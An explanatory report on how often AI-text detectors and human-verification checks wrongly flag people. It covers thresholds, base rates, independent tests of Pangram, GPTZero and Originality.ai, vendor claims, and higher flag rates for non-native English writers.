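# The costs of mistaking people for machines in AI detection and personhood checks

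## What does it mean to mistake a person for a machine?

Schools, publishers, websites and social networks use software to tell people from machines. Some programs analyze a text and estimate whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, wrote it. Others check how a visitor uses a web page, the visitor's phone, or a face in front of a camera. All of these checks can make two kinds of error. They can let a machine pass as a person, or they can classify a person as a machine or a person's own work as machine-made. The second kind is called a false positive, because a "positive" result here means "machine found".

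Websites mistook people for machines before ChatGPT existed. In 2005, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, wrote a note on the puzzles that websites use against bots. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"* warns that most such tests also block people who are blind, deaf or dyslexic. Detectors for machine-written text came later. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) traces early ones to 2019 and the model GPT-2, and describes a rush of new methods once language models came into wide use.

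### The checks a person may meet

An AI-text detector takes a finished text and returns a score or a label based only on its words. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator who doubted an answer could ask another question. A false positive occurs when the detector marks an essay as AI that a student wrote alone.

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a task that designers believe to be "relatively easy for humans but difficult for robots", according to W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019). A person who cannot do the task is a false positive. Many sites now show no puzzle and score the visitor in the background. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, reCAPTCHA rates each interaction from 0.0 (high risk) to 1.0 (low risk). Cloudflare's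 *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 to 99, on which a machine-learning model assigns scores based largely on browser signals and session features. A person whose browser or habits look automated gets a low score and may never learn of it.

Device attestation checks the device rather than the visitor. The phone or computer sends a cryptographic statement that it runs approved hardware and software, so a person with an unapproved device fails. Account checks look at behaviour over time. In March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts with signs of automated posting would have to "verify humanness", at first with passkeys or Face ID, as Engadget reported in *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The check is meant to establish whether a live human runs the account, not whether a human wrote the posts, and real people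 may still post AI-written text there.

A proof-of-personhood scheme lets someone show that they are one real, distinct person, ideally without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential with two requirements. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one, and the holder must have a different pseudonym for each online service, which neither the services nor the issuer can link to the others. Some schemes rely on a liveness check, which tests whether the face, hand or eye in front of a camera belongs to a living person rather than a picture, mask or synthetic video. A person is a false positive of a proof-of-personhood scheme if the scanner rejects them or they lack the document the issuer demands.

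Finally, provenance records travel with the content. They include signed metadata that describes how someone made a file, and watermarks, which are hidden signals that an AI company puts into its model's output. A person's own photograph can end up labeled as AI-made. Readers may also come to suspect work that has no record.

These checks have different defaults when there is no evidence either way. A text detector labels text as machine-written only if it finds some feature that points to a machine. A service that requires credentials or attestation treats a person who presents no proof the same as a bot. In practice this is a false positive, even though no software has classified the person as a machine.

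What happens next depends on whoever runs the check, so the cost of an identical error varies a great deal. Five kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Delay: a second puzzle, or a code sent by email, before the person gets through.
- Exclusion: the person cannot open the page, keep the account or use the service.
- Accusation: a teacher, editor or employer tells the person that they cheated, or tells others.
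- Sanction: an institution acts on the accusation, for example with a failing grade.
- Loss of privacy: the person hands over a face scan, an identity document or a history of drafts to clear themselves.

A score can cause delay or exclusion without anyone looking at it, while an accusation requires someone to read the result and believe it. An accusation may also do damage after the accuser withdraws it. Unlike the other harms, loss of privacy affects even people the check correctly identifies as human, if everyone has to submit to the scan.

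### Error rates, thresholds and base rates

Two numbers describe how often a check errs. The false positive rate is the share of human cases that it classes as machine. The false negative rate is the share of machine cases that it classes as human. Both depend on a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the detector's score as s, with higher values meaning "more likely AI", and the threshold as τ. The false positive rate is then the probability that s is at or above τ given that a human wrote the text, and the false negative rate is the probability that s is below τ given that an AI did. If τ goes up, fewer human texts reach it, but more AI texts slip under it. (On the Google and Cloudflare scales low numbers mean "machine", so everything runs in reverse.)

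The choice of τ can matter more than the choice of software. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces results for an early detector, GLTR, on a shared benchmark of texts. GLTR flagged every human text at a threshold of 0.25, 21% at 0.75, and only 0.05% at 0.95. A claim that a detector has "a low false positive rate" therefore means little without the threshold. Someone other than the detector's maker often sets that threshold. Google leaves the choice to the site owner, and suggests watching the traffic for a while before deciding. Cloudflare labels scores of 2 to 29 "likely automated" and 30 to 99 "likely human", and its customers write their own rules for blocking or challenging visitors. Cloudflare also warns them that scores can shift as its model learns, so an unchanged rule can start to block or challenge different people.

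To judge how far to trust a flag, a teacher needs to know the base rate as well as the detector's error rates. The base rate is the share of all checked cases that are machine-made. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 human-written ones. It flags 900 AI-written essays and 90 human-written ones, so 90 of its 990 flags are wrong, or one in eleven. The table shows the same detector at three base rates.

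| AI-written essays among 10,000 | Correct flags | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

With base rate b, false positive rate f and false negative rate m, the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − b)f ÷ [(1 − b)f + b(1 − m)].

In every row, the detector has a 1% chance of flagging any given essay by an honest student, but the chance that a flag is correct ranges from below 50% to about 99%. People often confuse these two quantities. A vendor's 1% false positive rate does not make a flag 99% certain. Nor is an honest student more likely to be flagged because many classmates cheat, although the teacher may be less willing to listen to that student. Schnell gives a harsher example, in which 1% of essays are AI-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on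 both kinds of text. Out of 10,000 essays, it would flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly.

He also asks what a result such as "98% AI-generated" means. It may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of the fraction of sentences that look AI-like, but most readers will take it as the probability that AI wrote the essay. Even a true probability would depend on the base rate of AI writing in the texts the maker used to calibrate the tool, which may differ from the base rate in the classroom.

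The share of AI-written text in a pool can change quickly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that forbids AI help. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that it classed as primarily AI-generated. A flag that would almost certainly have been a mistake in 2021 is now much more likely to be right in that pool. However, the 56% figure comes from the detector's own flags, and nobody has an independent count to check it against. Isley and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because makers usually tune such tools to avoid flagging human writing, even if that means missing some AI text.

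Each of those applicants also submitted five essays. If the false positive rate were 1% per essay and the errors were independent, an applicant who wrote all five unaided would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag. The errors are probably not independent, because a style that triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again. The average rate can therefore be 1% even if a small group of people face a far higher risk and a large group face almost none.

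### What counts as human-written

All this arithmetic assumes that every essay is written either by a human or by AI, but much real writing is a mix of both. A person might draft an essay and have a chatbot fix the grammar, write in Portuguese and have software translate it, or write every sentence from a model's outline. Schnell gives his own paper as an example. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and drafted parts of early versions, Schnell rewrote most sections, and other models edited and criticised the result.

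Researchers have not settled on a definition either. Geng and Poibeau compare several from the literature. One, from Crothers and colleagues, covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which, read literally, includes a spell-checked letter. Another covers only content that is "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent", so a model's bad prose would not qualify. There is also no clear point at which a human text edited by a model stops being human writing. Saha and Feizi (2025) built a dataset of such texts for *Almost AI, Almost Human* by having language models polish each of 300 human texts to varying degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to "major" ones, and from 1% of the words to 75%.

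The definition settles what counts as an error. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model rewrite 306 published abstracts from 2013–2015 to improve the prose, and Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 64% of the rewrites. If the rewritten abstracts still belong to their human authors, 64% of those authors stand wrongly suspected. If a rewrite by a model counts as AI text, the detector was right in those cases and its fault is the 36% that it missed. The verdicts are identical under both readings. (The prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so neither reading is silly.)

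Real institutions' rules have the same problem. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines policies that let reviewers of scientific papers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. A flag on a polished review is a false positive under such a policy but correct under a ban on all AI use. A reviewer could also break the rule without meaning to, because a model asked to polish a review would add new points if it had access to the paper under review, a generous word limit and no instruction to preserve content.

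Detector makers have responded with a middle category. GPTZero sorts texts into "human", "mixed" and "AI written", and puts a human draft that AI has rewritten under "AI written". A student who used a chatbot to tidy up an essay may well disagree with that label, and the student's university may have no rule about it. Schnell separates four claims that people tend to treat as one: that a text resembles machine writing, that a machine produced it, that a particular person used the machine, and that this use broke a rule. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. A detector can provide evidence for the first claim and perhaps the second, but it can't show whether the student's use broke a rule.

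### Why researchers test on old text

To measure a false positive rate, researchers need texts that they know to be human. Asking today's writers is risky, since some will not admit to using AI and others will not think of their grammar tool as AI. Researchers therefore usually use text from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. To test the June 2026 versions of three detectors, the research organisation Epoch AI used 495 human passages by 99 authors and checked each against an archived original from before 2022. Jabarian and Imas chose human passages from before 2020. *Style as a Confound* (2026), which concerns academic writing by non-native speakers of English, counts any verdict of "AI-generated" on documents from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive.

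The standard is good but has limits. A little of the text may be machine-written, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 existed before ChatGPT, although few people wrote with them. If the text is all human, every flag is wrong, so a test on it can measure how often a detector flags human writing but not how likely a flag is to be correct. Old public text may also have been in a detector's training data, which would make the detector look better than it is on new work.

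The most awkward problem is that human writing changes. Geng and Poibeau expect people who read a lot of model output to pick up its habits, and testing a detector on abstracts from 2014 cannot show how it treats those people's writing. Karr and colleagues scored abstracts from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025 as published. Pangram flagged none of the earlier abstracts and 14.9% of the later ones. The researchers call the 14.9% a "flag rate" rather than a false positive rate, because some of the recent authors may have used AI without saying so, and the abstracts don't show which ones.

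## How often do AI-text detectors flag human writing?

On full-length prose written before ChatGPT, the two most cautious commercial detectors now flag well under 1% of human passages, while a free detector that researchers still use as a baseline flagged more than half in one large test. Much of this gap comes from how each detector works and what text its makers trained it on.

### Scoring a text by how predictable it is

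One family of detectors relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The detector runs the text through a model and records, at each position, the probability of the word that actually came next. After "she poured herself a cup of", the word "tea" has a high probability and "gravel" a tiny one. For a text of N words, where pᵢ is the probability of word i, the perplexity is

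exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Language models mostly pick words that such models rate as likely, so their output tends to have low perplexity. The detector therefore treats low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

Early versions of GPTZero added a second measure, burstiness. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero used a version of GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each sentence, even when checking for ChatGPT text, and measured burstiness as the standard deviation of those values. Three sentences with perplexities of 10, 25 and 60 therefore have higher burstiness than three with 20, 21 and 22. High burstiness is more typical of people, who mix plain sentences with odd ones.

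Other detectors use the same probabilities differently. GLTR counts how many of the text's words were among the model's top 10 predictions, its top 100, its top 1,000 or further down, and a simple formula turns the four counts into a verdict. DetectGPT uses a second model to make small changes to the text, then measures how much less probable the altered versions are than the original. A large drop suggests a machine wrote the original, because its words were already close to those the model rated most probable.

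All of these methods fail on people who write predictably. They also fail on famous texts. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which language models have seen in training and can therefore predict well. (Emi and Spero work for Pangram, which sells a different kind of detector.)

### Training a classifier on labelled text

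The other kind of detector learns from examples. Developers train a neural network to tell apart texts labelled "human" and "AI". The network can pick up any difference between the two sets, including useless ones such as topic or length. Emi and Spero therefore asked a language model to write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text, on the same subject and of the same length. For example, the mirror of a review would cover the same business and give it the same number of stars.

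Their first classifiers stopped improving at about 98% accuracy, however many random examples they added, because most examples were too easy to teach the network anything. To get further they used a procedure called hard-negative mining, which retrains the classifier on the human texts that it got wrong:

1. Train a first classifier on about 40,000 examples from each genre.
2. Run it on a much larger pool of human texts, all from 2021 or earlier. Every "AI" verdict there is a mistake.
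3. Take up to 10,000 of these mistakes per genre, generate a mirror for each, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

Pangram trains its network on many human texts that look machine-made, each paired with a machine text that closely resembles it. After this training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on texts that Emi and Spero had held back from training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. Pangram also penalises the network more heavily for mislabelling a human text than for mislabelling an AI text (Emi, 2025, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*).

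The method works best where human text is plentiful. Pangram's pool held 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for the mining step. Testing on texts held back from the same pool can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Emi recalls an early version that did very well on held-back Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human articles in the dataset had oddly formatted pronunciation guides, and the network had learned to treat those as a sign of human writing.

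### Tests on writing from before ChatGPT

Outside tests are therefore more informative. Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source classifier built on RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human-written passages in six genres. The table gives the false positive rates they found.

| Genre (number of passages) | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
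|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (1,000) | 967 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| Résumés (192) | 790 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 69% |
| News (300) | 460 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% | 78% |
| Blogs (200) | 199 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 133 | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews (200) | 80 | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% | 31% |

RoBERTa and Pangram are both trained classifiers, so training a classifier does not by itself keep errors low. The RoBERTa classifier was trained to detect text from a 2019 model, and its scores barely separated human writing from the output of 2025 models. It also missed up to 51% of the AI passages, depending on the genre and the model that generated them.

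An ordinary user could not have chosen the thresholds behind these rates, because Jabarian and Imas set one for each detector and genre after seeing which passages were human. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. They also tested single thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 for all genres. With these, Pangram flagged at most 0.1% of the human passages, Originality.ai at most 0.3% and GPTZero 0.7%, while RoBERTa flagged at least 90%. The trade-off for Originality.ai's low rate was that it missed between 30% and 42% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

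Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. On passages under 50 words, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both in restaurant reviews. Only 160 human passages were this short, so one or two misclassified texts can produce rates this high. Originality.ai did not score some of these passages.

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the detectors, from June 2026, on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, a rate of 10% in that genre, compared with the 0.25% that Jabarian and Imas found for Originality.ai on novels. Jabarian and Imas used novels from before 2000, taken from the free online library Project Gutenberg, while Epoch AI used published short fiction and a later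 version of the detector. Either difference could explain the gap, so writers of short stories can't use the older result to predict how the current version will treat their work.

A detector that flags 0 of 495 human passages could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the passages are independent and the detector wrongly flags a share p of human passages, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁵, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.6%. (For any test without errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.) But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If the detector always treated an author's five passages alike, there would effectively be only 99 cases, and the limit would rise to about 3% of authors. The authors were also well-known writers who have published a lot. Students and office workers write differently,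 and less of their writing is online for a developer to train on.

Epoch AI measured misses on the same versions. When three frontier models wrote from a basic prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of the passages. When the models first read five passages by an author and then imitated the style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing all three missed about a quarter or more. (Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's figure to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.)

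Larger samples narrow the range for Pangram's false-positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. It flagged one, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0005% to 0.11% for the rate on such abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593 (8%), including neither of Pangram's two. Smaller tests gave similar results. Pangram 4 labelled one of 3,000 human passages as AI-assisted in *SnapJudge* (2026), and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources* (2026).

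Because of this caution, Pangram misses a good deal of AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite abstracts, and Pangram labelled between 6.5% and 80% of the rewrites "fully human-written", depending on the model. In *SnapJudge*, it caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs. A school or journal that wants to catch more might run several detectors and act if any of them flags a text, but this raises the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Together they flagged 12%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 21%, so the detectors shared some of their mistakes but far from all.

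### Admissions essays and "mixed" verdicts

Isley and colleagues studied admissions essays, which are closer to what institutions check because ordinary applicants wrote them with a lot at stake and never published them. They treat every flag as a mistake for the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT. The table gives the range of flag rates over those cycles.

| Verdict counted as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
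|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI written" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

An admissions office that acted only on a clear "AI" verdict from Pangram would have suspected at most one honest applicant in 200. If it had also acted on "mixed" verdicts, it would have suspected between one in 16 and one in 8. A vendor could truthfully quote the low rate to an office that follows the harsher policy. None of Epoch AI's 495 human passages received a "mixed" verdict, so that test on well-known writers did not reveal the higher rate.

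The errors clustered only slightly on particular applicants, so any applicant in this pool might have drawn a flag. In the 2020 cycle, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of essays under its broadest definition. If each applicant's five essays had been flagged independently at that rate, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was 6.4%.

Flag rates were highest in the 2022 cycle, whose deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release. With "mixed" results included, the share of applicants Pangram flagged rose from 7.2% to 11.9%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Isley and colleagues assume that almost nobody used a language model that year. If some applicants did use an earlier writing tool, the true error rate is lower than the table shows.

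How a text is prepared also affects the verdict. Before scoring the essays, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay prompts and leftover formatting codes. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. These essays cover all six cycles, so some may have been AI-written. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for a recent version of the detector, advises users to remove such material and to submit plain text or Word files rather than PDFs. Most published tests did not cover what happens when a teacher uploads a PDF with the assignment printed at the top.

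### Flags on recent writing

None of these tests covers people writing today. Karr and colleagues' study of published abstracts comes closest. Pangram's flag rate rose from zero for abstracts from 2013–2015 to 14.9% for those from 2023–2025, and GPTZero's rate rose similarly, from zero to 8.9%. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology.

Some of the recent authors surely used AI. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that language models had modified at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, which is close to Pangram's flag rate, although the fields differ. The traditional style of theology cannot explain the flags, because the detectors flagged no theology abstracts from the earlier period. The tools that authors use may have changed since then, or authors may write differently after years of reading text from chatbots. The false positive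 rate could range from zero, if all the flagged authors used AI, to about 15%, if none of the authors did. The abstracts alone cannot narrow this range, and a stricter threshold would not help, since Pangram's flag rate fell only from 15.8% to 14.9% when Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.

Karr and colleagues also asked a small general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge the same abstracts. It flagged 47% of those from 2013–2015, all written years before ChatGPT. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that frontier models, which are stronger, rarely classified a fully human document as AI. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot may not know which kind of model it uses.

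### What vendors claim

Each vendor profits from publishing a low false positive rate, because schools and publishers want to avoid accusing honest people. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to universities, reports a rate of 0.51% on academic documents. GPTZero, which sells its detector to schools and businesses, claims 1%. Both figures come from Emi, whose company, Pangram, competes with Turnitin and GPTZero and gains from the comparison. He adds that Pangram's test of GPTZero found a rate of 2.01%.

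Independent tests of GPTZero have mostly found lower false positive rates than the company claims. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that an early version flagged about 2% of human abstracts and caught only 24% of ChatGPT's. In later tests, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human texts (Jabarian and Imas), 0.1% to 0.3% of admissions essays (Isley and colleagues, whom GPTZero gave free access) and none of Epoch AI's passages. Turnitin's 0.51% is the company's own claim, and none of these researchers tested its detector. At that rate, a university that receives 100,000 human-written papers a year would have about 500 wrongly flagged.

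Pangram claims the lowest false positive rates. In March 2025, Emi put its overall rate at about 1 in 10,000, with 0.004% for academic essays and 0.23% for recipes. In May 2026, Masrour and colleagues reported 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.49% for poetry. For Pangram 4, released that summer, the company claims 0.0041%, or one error in about 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Pangram has a large commercial stake in these figures, as its monthly users grew from 2,700 to 120,000 in the year to June 2026.

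The large independent samples fit a rate of around 1 or 2 in 10,000 for ordinary edited prose. They are too small to confirm 0.0041%, which would take about 73,000 human texts without an error. One independent test found a clearly higher rate. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran several detectors on 150 human-written articles from American newspapers and magazines. Pangram flagged three, or 2%, and GPTZero flagged one. Two months later, Emi gave a rate of 0.001% for news articles, which would make three errors in 150 almost impossible. The company may have improved the detector in the meantime, or its own news articles may have been easier to classify. Masrour and colleagues now report no errors on the same articles, but they warn against relying on public benchmarks because developers can easily train on them.

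### How well human readers do

Russell and colleagues paid readers to judge articles, half written by humans and half by models such as GPT-4o, and to explain each decision. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, wrongly called about 52% of the human articles AI. They caught 57% of the AI articles, so their judgments were close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at an average of 4 out of 5. Many took rare or "fancy" words as a sign of AI, as well as a neutral tone, which is common in careful human writing. Similarly, in a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, untrained readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human text.

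Five other readers often used language models for writing and editing. Individually, they flagged between 1.3% and 12% of the 150 human articles, and one flagged 30% in a single batch. Their majority vote flagged none, and its only error across all 300 articles was missing one AI text. Voting helps because readers make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, an average error rate of 5.6% would lead three or more of the five to wrongly flag the same human article only about once in 600 articles. Acting on any single flag has the opposite effect, and it raised the combined false-positive rate of Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors to 12%.

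These five readers were unusual. Russell and colleagues first found one reader who did very well, then looked for others with a similar background. All were native English speakers. They read professionally edited journalism, earned $2 per article and had to justify every verdict. An institution could hire such a panel for a disputed case but could hardly do so for every essay.

Isley and colleagues studied admissions officers, who are closer to the people who usually form these suspicions. Five officers rated up to 100 essays each on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI", though one gave nearly every essay the same rating. For a pair of one AI essay and one human essay, their ratings ranked the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays the officers suspected were AI. The study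 used GPTZero's verdicts as the answer key, so the officers' true accuracy could be somewhat better or worse.

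## Which writers are flagged most often, and why?

Researchers have most often found higher false positive rates among people who write English as a second language. In a well-known 2023 test, detectors flagged these writers' essays more than ten times as often as essays by American schoolchildren. Most newer tests have found a gap between almost zero and 8 percentage points, depending on the detector and its threshold. The evidence of a gap is weaker for autistic writers and speakers of some dialects. The causes of these gaps are less clear.

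### The TOEFL essays of 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven public detectors in March 2023 on two sets of essays written by people. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written by 2020 for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays.

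Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (98%) were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 were flagged by all seven. (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly gives the 98% as a single detector's rate.) If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most, so the 18 probably had something in common that set off every detector. Liang and colleagues found that these essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was more predictable.

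People who write in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which could make their text more predictable. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the eighth-graders' words, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Perplexity rose in the first case and fell in the second, consistent with this explanation.

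ChatGPT's changes made both sets of essays partly machine-written, which might explain why the detectors flagged more of the eighth-grade essays after they were simplified. It cannot explain why the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT revised them. The same weakness can also help people who cheat. When Liang and colleagues told ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admissions essays in "literary language", the detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

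They also looked at 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose 2022 deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even when the papers had similar review scores. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), and an author's country is only a rough guide to their native language. Du and Koga (2025) raise this objection in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* to a later study that treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, although many of them grew up or trained elsewhere.

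### Objections and Turnitin's reply

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study. They warned that the samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, also criticise the sample size. (They add that the study did not say which detectors it used, but its methods section lists all seven.)

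The choice of groups is a more serious problem. The writers differed in age, country and task as well as native language, and essays from one Chinese forum represented all non-native writing. *Style as a Confound* makes a similar criticism of research that compares different populations of writers. The word-choice experiments largely avoid this problem because they compare each essay with a rewritten version of itself.

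By August 2023, Quill.org and CommonLit had withdrawn AI Writing Check, one of the seven detectors, saying generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect. OpenAI had also shut down a detector because of low accuracy, as The Markup reported in *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023).

Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and the company defended it. In May 2023 Turnitin raised the minimum text length from 150 to 300 words because the detector was more accurate on longer texts, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). That August its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told The Markup that the training data included multilingual students' writing and that the company's unpublished research had so far found no bias. In October Turnitin scientist David Adamson published *Turnitin's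 AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. Chambers and Kelley recount in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026) that a significant gap did appear in texts below the 300-word minimum.

*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) weighed these conflicting results and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that detectors had such a bias.

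Length is probably part of the answer. If learners tend to write shorter essays, a minimum length would protect them more than other students. But length does not explain why changing the vocabulary of the same essays moved the flag rate by about 50 points, unless ChatGPT also made them much longer or shorter. Turnitin's finding also comes from the company's test of its own detector.

### Does the gap persist?

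Some recent publications still give figures like those of 2023. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, an April 2026 systematic review about medical students, reports that across six experiments, detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native writers' texts and 3.2% of native speakers' texts. These medians do not apply to every current detector, because some now make almost no errors on either group.

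Hao (2026) argues in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that critics have overreacted to a finding from a small dataset, and that carefully developed detectors "do not necessarily bias against non-native English speakers". The evidence comes from two 2024 studies that Hao co-wrote at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. ETS researchers built detectors for GRE essays and compared their errors on native and non-native writers. According to ETS, these detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy.

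The GRE is a favourable setting for a detector because candidates answer known questions under supervision, and ETS has a large stock of genuine essays, many by non-native writers, for training and testing. A detector trained on those essays is unlikely to treat simple vocabulary as a sign of machine writing. The ETS result is good evidence that developers can avoid the gap in such conditions, but weak evidence about a general-purpose detector that a teacher uses on homework. Hao warns in the same chapter that error rates may differ for second-language writers.

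Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on 25,021 texts by second-language writers, and no errors on Liang and colleagues' 91 essays. The company says the 0.032% rate is not significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01%. But 0.032% of those texts is eight errors, and at the general rate there would be two or three. If the texts were independent and the general rate were exactly 0.01%, eight or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such tests. So there may still be a gap, but it is about two extra errors in 10,000 texts.

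Open detectors, which anyone can download and run, show larger gaps. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four of them on texts from many groups, including about 4,000 school essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students. The paper does not clearly define the "recall" it reports for human texts, but its other figures are consistent with recall being the share of those texts that a detector classified as human. The table converts those shares into false positive rates.

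| Test | Detector | Learners' texts flagged | Others' texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Average of seven | 61% | 5% |
| Basu and colleagues | ZipPy | 83% | 77% |
| Basu and colleagues | E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| Basu and colleagues | RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| Basu and colleagues | Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| Pangram (own test) | Pangram | 0.03% | 0.01% |

All four open detectors flagged learners more often, though by far less than in 2023. ZipPy and E5-small flagged most essays by either group, so at these settings they are unusable for any student. (Basu, Zhang and Raheja work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers an AI detector of its own.)

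In the largest comparison, Stowe and colleagues ran 16 public detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were English learners. They used regression to estimate how much each of a writer's traits contributed to a detector's mistakes. Ten detectors were significantly more likely to misclassify English learners' essays, two were significantly less likely, and four showed no clear difference.

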